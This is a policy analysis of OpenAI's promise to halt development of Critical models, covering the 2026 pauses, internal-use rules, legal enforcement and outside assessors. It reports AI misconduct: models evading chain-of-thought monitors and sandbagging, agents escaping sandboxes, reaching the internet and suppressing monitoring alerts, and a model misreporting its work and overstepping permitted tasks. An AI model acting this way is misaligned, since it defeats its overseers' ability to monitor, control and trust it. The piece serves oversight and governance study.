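OpenAI also wrote in the system card that, because of Astra's cyber abilities and its ability to act autonomously, "our Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even for internal deployment". This is clearer than anything in section 4.4 of the framework, but requiring safeguards is different from requiring a halt. The statement fits the view that employees may use a Critical model once it has better protections, and that the instruction to halt concerns only development. The statement may also refer to the rule on large-scale internal deployment at the High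 level, which OpenAI based on the same combination of hacking and autonomy.

OpenAI relied on monitoring instead of a complete halt, so the monitors' effectiveness matters. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out while working on a task. In tests, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

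OpenAI pointed out that most of these findings came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. Other results were more reassuring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. However, a model that is better at hiding its reasoning might also receive fewer flags. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model reliable.

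METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep OpenAI's system from monitoring hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They found it during a pilot review earlier in the year and reported it on 22 October. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. It isn't clear whether this weakness existed while OpenAI was relying on the monitors for Astra.

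### Whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard

OpenAI could resume development as soon as it had specified the right safeguards and security controls. It clearly had some requirements by 7 August, because it was using them to decide which Astra activities to pause, but it is less clear whether they were complete enough to count as a Critical standard.

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that over the preceding weeks it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements for its frontier research. One was that breaking into a single workload should not be enough for a model to reach the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI had specified many of its security controls. It also wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run, but was still deciding how much it needed.

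The restart on 28 August is better evidence that a standard existed. OpenAI wrote that it resumed the large run after putting "the new safety and security requirements" in place, which goes further than the clause requires. But OpenAI didn't publish those requirements or describe them as its Critical standard.

OpenAI came closest to publishing a standard four days later, in the post announcing that Astra was Critical. Under the heading "Safeguards required for critical capabilities", it said its safeguards had to robustly prevent malicious people from using Astra to attack hardened systems, and quickly detect and contain harmful unauthorised actions by the model. These aims don't include a test that an outsider could use to decide whether OpenAI had met them.

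In the system card's section on internal deployment, OpenAI lists encryption for saved versions of Astra, stricter access controls, monitoring of all work with tools, and staff who can stop that work. It doesn't specify when each measure was in place or call the measures a Critical standard.

OpenAI had probably specified enough by 28 August to satisfy the clause. There is less evidence that it satisfied the clause during the previous three weeks, when it let some Astra training continue while still developing its requirements.

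### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

One possible defence of OpenAI's conduct is that it did not formally find Astra to be Critical until 1 September. Before then, it had said only that it could not rule this out. A forecast that a model will become Critical requires only extra safeguards, which OpenAI added in August. By the time of the formal finding, OpenAI had requirements for continuing development, so it arguably no longer had a reason to halt.

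OpenAI also did more than the clause's wording requires. It kept work paused until the systems involved met its requirements, and it delayed the large RL run even though it had not yet found Astra to be Critical.

If this defence is right, the clause would never force a company to halt development. The company could keep saying that a model might be Critical, continue training while it prepared safeguards, and announce the formal decision once they were ready. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed its decision for this reason, and 25 days is not long for testing a model of this kind. But if the instruction to halt can expire before it takes effect, it adds little to the ordinary duty to improve safeguards.

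The opposing case depends on what Astra could do in early August, not on when OpenAI made its decision, because the framework defines Critical by a model's abilities. In September, OpenAI attributed its firmer conclusion to additional evidence and evaluations, which suggests that Astra may already have been Critical on 7 August. If so, the safest reading of the clause would have required OpenAI to stop all further training immediately, until the standard was complete. OpenAI instead allowed training that met its new security requirements.

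Forlini read the clause this way, writing that the framework "had committed OpenAI to pausing model development once that threshold was reached". Axios described it as a duty only to slow development. The clause's instruction is to "halt", a word OpenAI did not use in its posts of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September. It wrote of pausing certain activities, slowing "the pace of scaling", holding back some runs, and delaying "parts of Astra's development and release".

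The two-week pause is weak evidence that OpenAI complied. It probably began before the company had concluded anything about Astra, and in September OpenAI said that the pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident and gave it time to secure its training systems. In August, however, OpenAI had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and its post of 18 August had mentioned Astra and rapid progress in its research as well as the incident. Even if Astra was part of the reason, the pause applied only to some training, and part of that training was for other models.

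In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. She argued that "pacing the frontier", a phrase from a public letter that leading AI companies had signed, means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than waiting for a fixed period. By that measure, a three-week halt would achieve little if OpenAI's safeguards weren't good enough when work resumed.

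Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He also thought more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause, so the company had a reason to act regardless of what its framework required. But he warned that how long such efforts last and how strong they are would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

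Altman defended the decision by writing that OpenAI had always said it would "take action" if capabilities seemed to be outstripping safety and alignment. That commitment is easier to meet than a promise to halt, because almost any extra precaution would count as action. Axios noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases but that "neither is stopping".

Anthropic reached a similar position without pausing. Four days before OpenAI's post of 18 August, it said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios presented the two companies as diverging, and their public messages did differ, but both were willing to continue work that had adequate safeguards. OpenAI had found that many of its own systems did not yet have them.

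On the most literal reading, OpenAI probably kept its promise, if its unpublished requirements counted as a Critical standard. But it didn't do what most people would expect of a company that had promised to halt development. The uncertainty is partly because the clause lets OpenAI decide both when a model becomes Critical and what would be enough to continue.

The evidence also only partly fits Karnofsky's prediction that no leading company would unilaterally pause or slow significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI did slow down, and its measures of 7 August followed from a judgement under its framework. But the Hugging Face incident had already caused the broadest interruption to training, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI would have slowed down because of the framework alone.

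### The September pause stopped internal use too

OpenAI stopped more of its internal work in September, although it had not found that another model had reached Critical. After a research model got past its network isolation on 20 September, OpenAI paused work with its most capable models for 11 days. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an automated summary of a report in The Verge, describes the pause as covering all training, evaluation and inference with tools.

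OpenAI's account of the restart also shows that the pause covered internal use. On 1 October, it resumed RL training and "internal inference of our frontier models", according to a statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* describes this as resuming the "internal use" of OpenAI's most advanced systems. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, which doesn't fit an 11-day pause ending on 1 October.

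If the company in the earlier example had followed this policy, it would have had to switch off all agents built on its most capable models, including those that had caused no trouble. Under the policy of 7 August, many of them could have kept running in approved environments. The September pause therefore restricted internal use much more, although OpenAI imposed it because of what one model had done, without waiting for a capability determination.

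OpenAI could respond to the failure itself without first settling whether staff use was a form of development, or whether the model that reached the internet could attack hardened systems. But the halt clause didn't require this response, so OpenAI was also free to choose a narrower pause or to end the pause whenever it was satisfied.

OpenAI apparently kept using some advanced models during those 11 days. Before resuming training, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says these tests used "our strongest models". The company could hardly have tested its defences against such models without running any. A halt on development needs a similar exception for safety testing, and both exceptions carry the same risk, because the tests require agents to look for a way out.

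According to the statement in The Tribune, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services. These let them escape from sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting agents down. It reported that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially use while hiding their activity from its monitors.

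OpenAI resumed its large run on 28 August because its new requirements were in place. Twenty-three days later, a research model got around its network isolation. The model may have been training in a different environment from the large run, and OpenAI contained the incident. Still, the failure suggests that specifying security controls, and even putting them in place, was not enough to establish that they worked, which is a problem for a clause that requires only a written standard.

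After the pause, OpenAI barred internet access for frontier training. It said in its October post that it treats research environments differently from products because a model in development may not yet have finished its safety and alignment training, whereas customers use a later version with the company's production safeguards.

OpenAI seems to have gone ahead with products built on Astra during the pause. On 29 September, two days before internal work resumed, it added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the released model. For a short time, OpenAI may have restricted its employees' use of its most capable models more than customers' use of Astra. This would make sense if the pause was mainly about unreleased models, but OpenAI's account refers only to "frontier models", without naming them.

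### GPT-6.1 Astra and the decision to withhold a release

During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, announcing on 28 September that the model had not met its safety and alignment standards. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without asking for further instructions.

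Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users about its work. According to Rai, Jain added that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. That would allow a lower bar for use inside the company. A lower bar might be reasonable for researchers studying the model in a sandbox, but harder to justify for engineers using it on live company systems, where it could do serious damage by exceeding its authority.

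The decision blocked external deployment, but Rai does not mention a ban on further training or internal use. OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle more complex tasks with less human help and was expected to add it to ChatGPT and Codex. Employees would have had reason to use it in their own work, either to test it or because it was more capable.

These statements don't establish how much internal use continued. If GPT-6.1 Astra was among OpenAI's most capable models, as seems likely, the September pause would have stopped employees from using it with tools until 1 October. OpenAI then resumed internal inference of its frontier models, which could have included GPT-6.1 Astra. Unless OpenAI restricted the model separately, employees could again give it tasks, even though OpenAI considered it too likely to exceed its authority for customers to use.

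## Who can lift, reinterpret or enforce the promise

OpenAI decided for itself when to end its pauses in August and October 2026. Its halt clause gives it much the same freedom, because the company interprets the clause, can rewrite it and judges when work can resume. So far, law and outside scrutiny limit that freedom only a little.

### How a halt can end

A halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. For cybersecurity, the only category in which it has rated a model Critical, OpenAI wrote that it must have specified "safeguards and security controls standards". The extra word "standards" is probably an editing slip, but taken literally it would let the company restart development once it had written the standards, before it had chosen any safeguards.

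OpenAI's separate duty to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development is stricter than the halt clause. The halt clause would let a company restart a halted RL run once it had written a standard for safeguards. The separate duty would require the company to build the safeguards and judge them good enough before restarting.

It isn't clear how OpenAI would make that judgement. When someone proposes a deployment, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend going ahead, ask for more testing or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI has not set out equivalent steps for restarting training.

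The advisory group could not keep a halt in place against the wishes of the leadership, which decides whether to accept any remaining risk. The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Only the board can overrule the leadership, but the framework doesn't require the leadership to notify the board before ending a halt.

The group's role in OpenAI's newer reviews is even less certain, because in November 2026 OpenAI wrote only that its determinations at each stage, including internal deployment, "may be reviewed" with the group.

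OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise. It must share information to support its claim that it is still more protective than the competitor.

This could shorten a halt by lowering the standard that OpenAI has to specify. If the rival had no safeguards, OpenAI could stay ahead of it with very few. But OpenAI may struggle to meet the conditions. It has described pausing its own training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology site relaying a TechCrunch report. Without knowing that, it could hardly prove that its own safeguards were stronger.

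Competitors' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions when none of these conditions apply. When the advisory group assesses the safeguards for a deployment, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including models from other companies that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much this affected the assessment.

Meta's framework lets the company consider cost at the critical level, because Meta itself would judge which security measures are "commercially practicable". But Meta must still validate its safeguards before it continues development, which it would struggle to do if the weights were easy to steal.

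OpenAI can also change the rule. It calls its framework "a living document" and promises to review it at least once a year. The advisory group comments on proposed changes, but the leadership decides, so the same leaders who would have to obey a halt can rewrite the clause that requires it. The revision Constantin reported in August 2026 was under way just as the clause was about to matter for the first time.

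The table lists ways OpenAI could end or avoid a halt under the 2025 framework, and what it would have to make public.

| Route | What OpenAI needs | What OpenAI must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that the model is not Critical | A judgement based on all the evidence | Its test results, if it makes a major deployment |
| Specify a Critical standard | Safeguards and security controls that would meet the standard | Nothing before a major deployment |
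| Lower the standard because of a rival | Confirmation of the rival's conduct and a finding that overall risk would not meaningfully rise | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are stronger |
| Accept the remaining risk | A decision by the leadership | Its reasoning, if it makes a major deployment |
| Change the framework | Advice from the advisory group and a decision by the leadership | The framework sets no deadline |

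### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic withdrew a promise of this kind in February 2026. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A 2025 version specified that if Anthropic had a model that needed stronger security than it could yet provide, it would pause training any equally capable model until it had implemented that security and established that it was sufficient. This condition was harder to meet than OpenAI's because a written specification would not have satisfied it.

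Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A model that would have required a pause in January might therefore not require one in March, even if it was just as dangerous and Anthropic's safeguards were just as weak.

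Anthropic's main reason for revising its pledge was that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Karnofsky also argued that the old pledge put pressure on the people who assessed risk. That argument is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because a threshold is of little use if assessors are afraid to declare that a model has crossed it. But the revision also shows that a company can withdraw a promise before it becomes hard to keep, and nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept the old one.

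Anthropic has since slowed down without a pledge requiring it to. InfoCom reports that the company told TechCrunch it had decided to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and that the decision had nothing to do with any security incident. This fits Karnofsky's view that a company can pause when it sees good reason to, without having promised to in advance. Without such a pledge, Anthropic was free to choose the length of the delay, or not to delay at all.

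### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI disputed what one of its framework's rules meant, without changing the framework. It had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

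The dispute seems to be about the rule that requires these safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cybersecurity capability. This is the framework's clearest rule on internal use, so the dispute is a useful guide to how OpenAI might treat a vaguer one.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

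The phrase comes from the framework's column explaining the risk, where OpenAI warned that a model with both hacking ability and long-range autonomy might get around sandboxes and monitoring. The column listing the required safeguards contains no such condition. The plainer reading is that a High rating is enough to require the safeguards, though OpenAI's reading is possible, since a rule written for a particular danger arguably need not apply where that danger is absent.

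Another part of the framework slightly favours the plainer reading. In its table of research categories, OpenAI's potential response to long-range autonomy is to require a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any tracked category. The High rating again triggers the requirement. However, OpenAI calls this only a potential response, and it might apply only to models that already have long-range autonomy.

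Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI accepted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

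The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. The clarification appeared in the release documents, so outsiders learned of the extra condition only when OpenAI was already relying on it. OpenAI could likewise wait until it was continuing work on a Critical model to say how it had always interpreted "further development" in the halt clause.

Nobody with authority over OpenAI publicly settled the question at the time. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with California law, and the state Attorney General's office declined to say whether it was investigating.

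### What California law makes enforceable

The dispute mattered legally because SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover.

The law also covers internal use. It treats this separately from deployment, which it defines as making a model available to a third party. A developer's framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews risks and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. But the law doesn't specify a level of danger at which internal use must stop.

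Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law "basically just" requires a company to adopt a "voluntary safety plan" of its choice and be honest about it. A halt clause is enforceable under this part of the law only if the company puts one in its framework, and only while it stays there.

It therefore matters which document counts as the framework. In February, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the binding one. Three months later, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identified as its framework under SB 53. There is no evidence that the dispute led to this choice, but OpenAI's main legal document is now separate from the one containing the halt clause.

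OpenAI did not carry the halt promise into the new document. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until it has added enough mitigations, but it doesn't promise to stop developing the model. The nearest equivalent is a provision that OpenAI may approve a model for "continued development and internal use" when the risk is acceptable. This implies OpenAI would approve neither if the risk was unacceptable, but a court would probably want something more explicit before penalising a company for continuing to train a model.

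The legal document's risk tiers don't require a halt either. For the top cyberattack tier, which corresponds to Critical, the document only gives examples of what such a model can do.

Someone trying to enforce the clause could argue that OpenAI incorporated it by reference when it wrote that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices". But OpenAI also said that it uses the Preparedness Framework where its practices go beyond legal requirements, which suggests it regards the halt as voluntary.

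In some respects the legal document is stricter. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the level that the Preparedness Framework addresses. OpenAI also wrote there that, as a precaution, it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. That sentence described past practice and was not a promise, but if OpenAI had done the same with Astra, the halt clause might have applied several weeks earlier.

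### What the EU Code of Practice adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the broadest rule. Its safety and security chapter allows a company that has signed the Code to continue to develop a model, put it on the market or use it only if the company has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must reduce them before proceeding. The Code lists use separately from development, so a company could not exempt the several hundred engineers in the earlier example just by disputing what "development" means.

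Each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, and the Code is voluntary. OpenAI signed it, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. The EU's AI Act, the law behind the Code, is binding, and the European Commission can fine a company that breaks it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act's preamble indicates that its duties should not apply to a company's own model used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only the company's engineers use might therefore fall outside the rules until the company prepares to sell it.

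OpenAI's legal document likewise covers only some internal use. It is also just the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains for the EU, so outsiders can't check whether the full version contains a rule on halting.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the state wants a judge to order changes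 to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the allegedly risky ones.

California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. The state could make the same kind of argument against a company that publicly promised to halt development and then continued, even if SB 53 does not cover that promise.

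These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes how the state presents the problem. According to CBS News in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He also said OpenAI had been open about the incident and would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

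### What outsiders can see of a halt

The Attorney General can demand documents from OpenAI but says the company has not provided enough. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. It allegedly answered subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

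The public would learn even less about a halt. OpenAI promises to publish its Preparedness Framework results for "major deployments", but it may redact them to protect safety or intellectual property. If a model never left the company, OpenAI could halt its development and restart it without telling anyone. In August 2026, OpenAI chose to announce its pauses, but outsiders had to rely on its account of which work had stopped.

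Internal use is especially hard to observe, sometimes even for the company. According to the lawsuit, as cited by the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. If agents could do this during a halt, the company's records might wrongly show that the agents had stopped.

OpenAI has since built a system that could make a halt easier to verify. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research task now has an identifier in a central service called Control Room. The software that runs a model must get permission from this service before producing any output. If staff or an automated monitor stops the task, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it works again,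 although at first this safeguard applied only to frontier research.

An auditor with access to Control Room's records could in principle see which tasks OpenAI had stopped, and when. But this relies on OpenAI's own description of the system. Control Room covers the company's research infrastructure, so its records might not include an engineer's use of a model for ordinary work on other company systems.

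### What the embedded assessors may examine

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on the day California sued, named four organisations that would work with the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of safety controls.

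| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on access or publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control in training, tests or internal use, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves the employees they interview and may redact confidential information from two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | One run; OpenAI and METR have not settled the scope of a second study, on monitoring |
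| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings |

The four assessors can see material the public can't, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR might be able to tell from a run's checkpoints and records when training stopped, but its task is to look for misaligned behaviour.

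Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the work that comes closest to internal use. Apollo's team will investigate whether models subvert human control while OpenAI's staff are using them. This would not establish whether the staff should have been using the models, because a model could behave perfectly while its users ignored a halt.

Apollo also can't freely publish what employees tell it. If an engineer mentioned that her team had kept using a model during a pause, Apollo could report this only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited the findings, so readers would at least know that something was missing. OpenAI may not demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

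Critics think the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. It also quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

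OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include information about how test results influence OpenAI's decisions to release a model but would still not cover its halt clause.

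Anthropic gave a six-person METR team employee-level access in October, but even that may not be enough to check a company's promises. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Checking a halt would be a narrower job, though, and a small team with the right records could probably tell whether a particular model had kept running.

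Employees are in the best position to notice a broken promise. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee may report a suspected violation or ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation, and SB 53 protects some safety staff who report to the authorities. But OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason was that they shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration, and that the dismissals may discourage others even if they were justified. All three former employees say the new arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden.

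### Why developers want to keep their promises revisable

AI companies argue that they can't write permanent rules while the science is immature. OpenAI says that it is constantly refining its practices and that many of the safeguards it lists need further research.

The history of OpenAI's halt clause supports this argument. In 2025, the company dropped what it called the "flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model" and began assessing each safeguard separately. If it had been unable to change the 2023 rule, it would have had to decide when a halt could end by using a test it no longer trusted.

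Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly argue for industry-wide limits. InfoCom reports that they want the limits to be adjustable as confidence in safety techniques grows, and want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A permanent limit based on perplexity might soon be useless. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

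These are good reasons to let companies correct a bad rule, but not to let a company's leadership make the change alone or to apply a new rule to a model that has already crossed the threshold. A company could announce changes in advance and keep the old rule for any model it was already testing.

OpenAI's legal document requires the company to present material changes to a board committee and publish them, with reasons, within 30 days of making them. The Preparedness Framework has no such deadline. Even with one, OpenAI could amend the halt clause, restart a training run and explain the change a month later. Its September pause lasted 11 days, so a halt of that length could end before anyone outside the company had seen the new rule.

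## What explicit internal-use rules add, and what they cost

A halt clause takes effect at the highest threshold, by which time employees and agents may have been using the model for months. Several developers have started writing separate rules for internal use, some of which apply from the day a model leaves its test environment. These rules take more work to write than a promise to stop because the company must decide in advance which uses are acceptable.

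### What the company has to decide

The company in the earlier example would first have to choose which models its rule covers. It could cover models above a capability threshold, or any model that clearly improves on the previous one. A rule based on improvement would also cover models with dangerous capabilities that have no threshold, such as skill at sabotage. But the company would have to add up small improvements, or a series of weekly updates could escape review.

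An internal-use rule would have to limit agents as well as people. OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A rule that named ten approved researchers would not have prevented this. The company needs to decide how many agents each person may run, whether those agents may start others, and whether they inherit all the permissions of the person who launched them.

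The agent's permissions probably matter most. An agent that can edit the training code might break a training run, but one with read-only access can't. The same engineer could therefore need approval for one task but not another.

Before anyone starts work, the company needs evidence that the use is safe, and it should decide what result would make it refuse. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists several arguments a company could make about a possibly misaligned model: that it can't carry out tasks on its own, that it reliably follows instructions or human values, that people and other AI systems can catch harmful actions in time, or that it lacks the permissions to do harm. Each argument needs different evidence, and an approval that relies on limited permissions should lapse when someone widens them.

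Work has to be monitored once it starts, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to bypass safeguards. After a serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to check whether it is a false alarm before OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

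A written deadline doesn't guarantee a quick stop. On 20 September, when an agent in training got around its network isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot, OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI stopped the work about two and a half hours after that. Either OpenAI considered the alert less serious, or its staff missed the deadline. The company therefore also has to decide who can end access without asking permission, and who can restore it.

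### OpenAI's rules for its own staff

The April 2025 framework's rule on large-scale internal deployment applies at the High level in cybersecurity but not in AI self-improvement, the gap that Stein-Perlman criticised. The gap is odd because a model can speed up OpenAI's research only if employees use it. OpenAI says it needs to have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches the High level in self-improvement. But the only specific duty at that level is to protect the model from theft, which does not protect the company from the model itself.

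Another provision could require a new review when staff give a model more to do. The framework applies to any significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model if the change makes the model's existing safety reports "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's examples include allowing fine-tuning and adding major features. Giving a coding agent access to the company's live systems might also qualify, although OpenAI doesn't list it as an example.

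OpenAI went further with Astra. Its new measures for this and similar models included "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", according to its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release. "Blocking" presumably means that staff can't use the model until it passes. The overview does not give the pass mark or explain whether Astra went through this process before its first, restricted period of internal use or only before more employees got access.

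By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before moving a model from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Before employees can use a model outside its sandbox, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour from its reasoning and actions. 日本時事新聞 reports that some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, while others replay records of earlier coding work inside the company. OpenAI then gives employees the model with the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. It also generally requires employees who use Codex, its coding system, to turn on a feature that sends risky actions to them for approval.

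These measures narrow the difference between staff and customers that worried Kwon and Casper, who described employees using versions of a model that never refuse a request. The measures also apply to models that have not been rated Critical. But OpenAI published them as a description of its current practice, not as part of its framework, and has not said what result would keep a model in its sandbox.

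### Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's rules

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, connects internal use to a different danger. Under its framework, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that reaches a "critical capability level", at which the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that Google would extend these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in machine learning research. They reasoned that such a model might act without direction and that companies would probably build it into how they develop and deploy AI.

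OpenAI's 2025 rule on internal use covers models that are skilled hackers but not models that are skilled researchers, which Google's extension does cover. Google's choice fits the danger of internal use better, since a company mainly wants a skilled researcher model to work on other models. In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" in some areas to identify less extreme risks sooner. Its announcement does not say whether these lower levels also bring rules on internal use, and it does not define "large-scale".

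Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies. Its February 2026 policy instead bases the threshold partly on use. At that threshold, Anthropic promises reports but only recommends a strong argument against sabotage.

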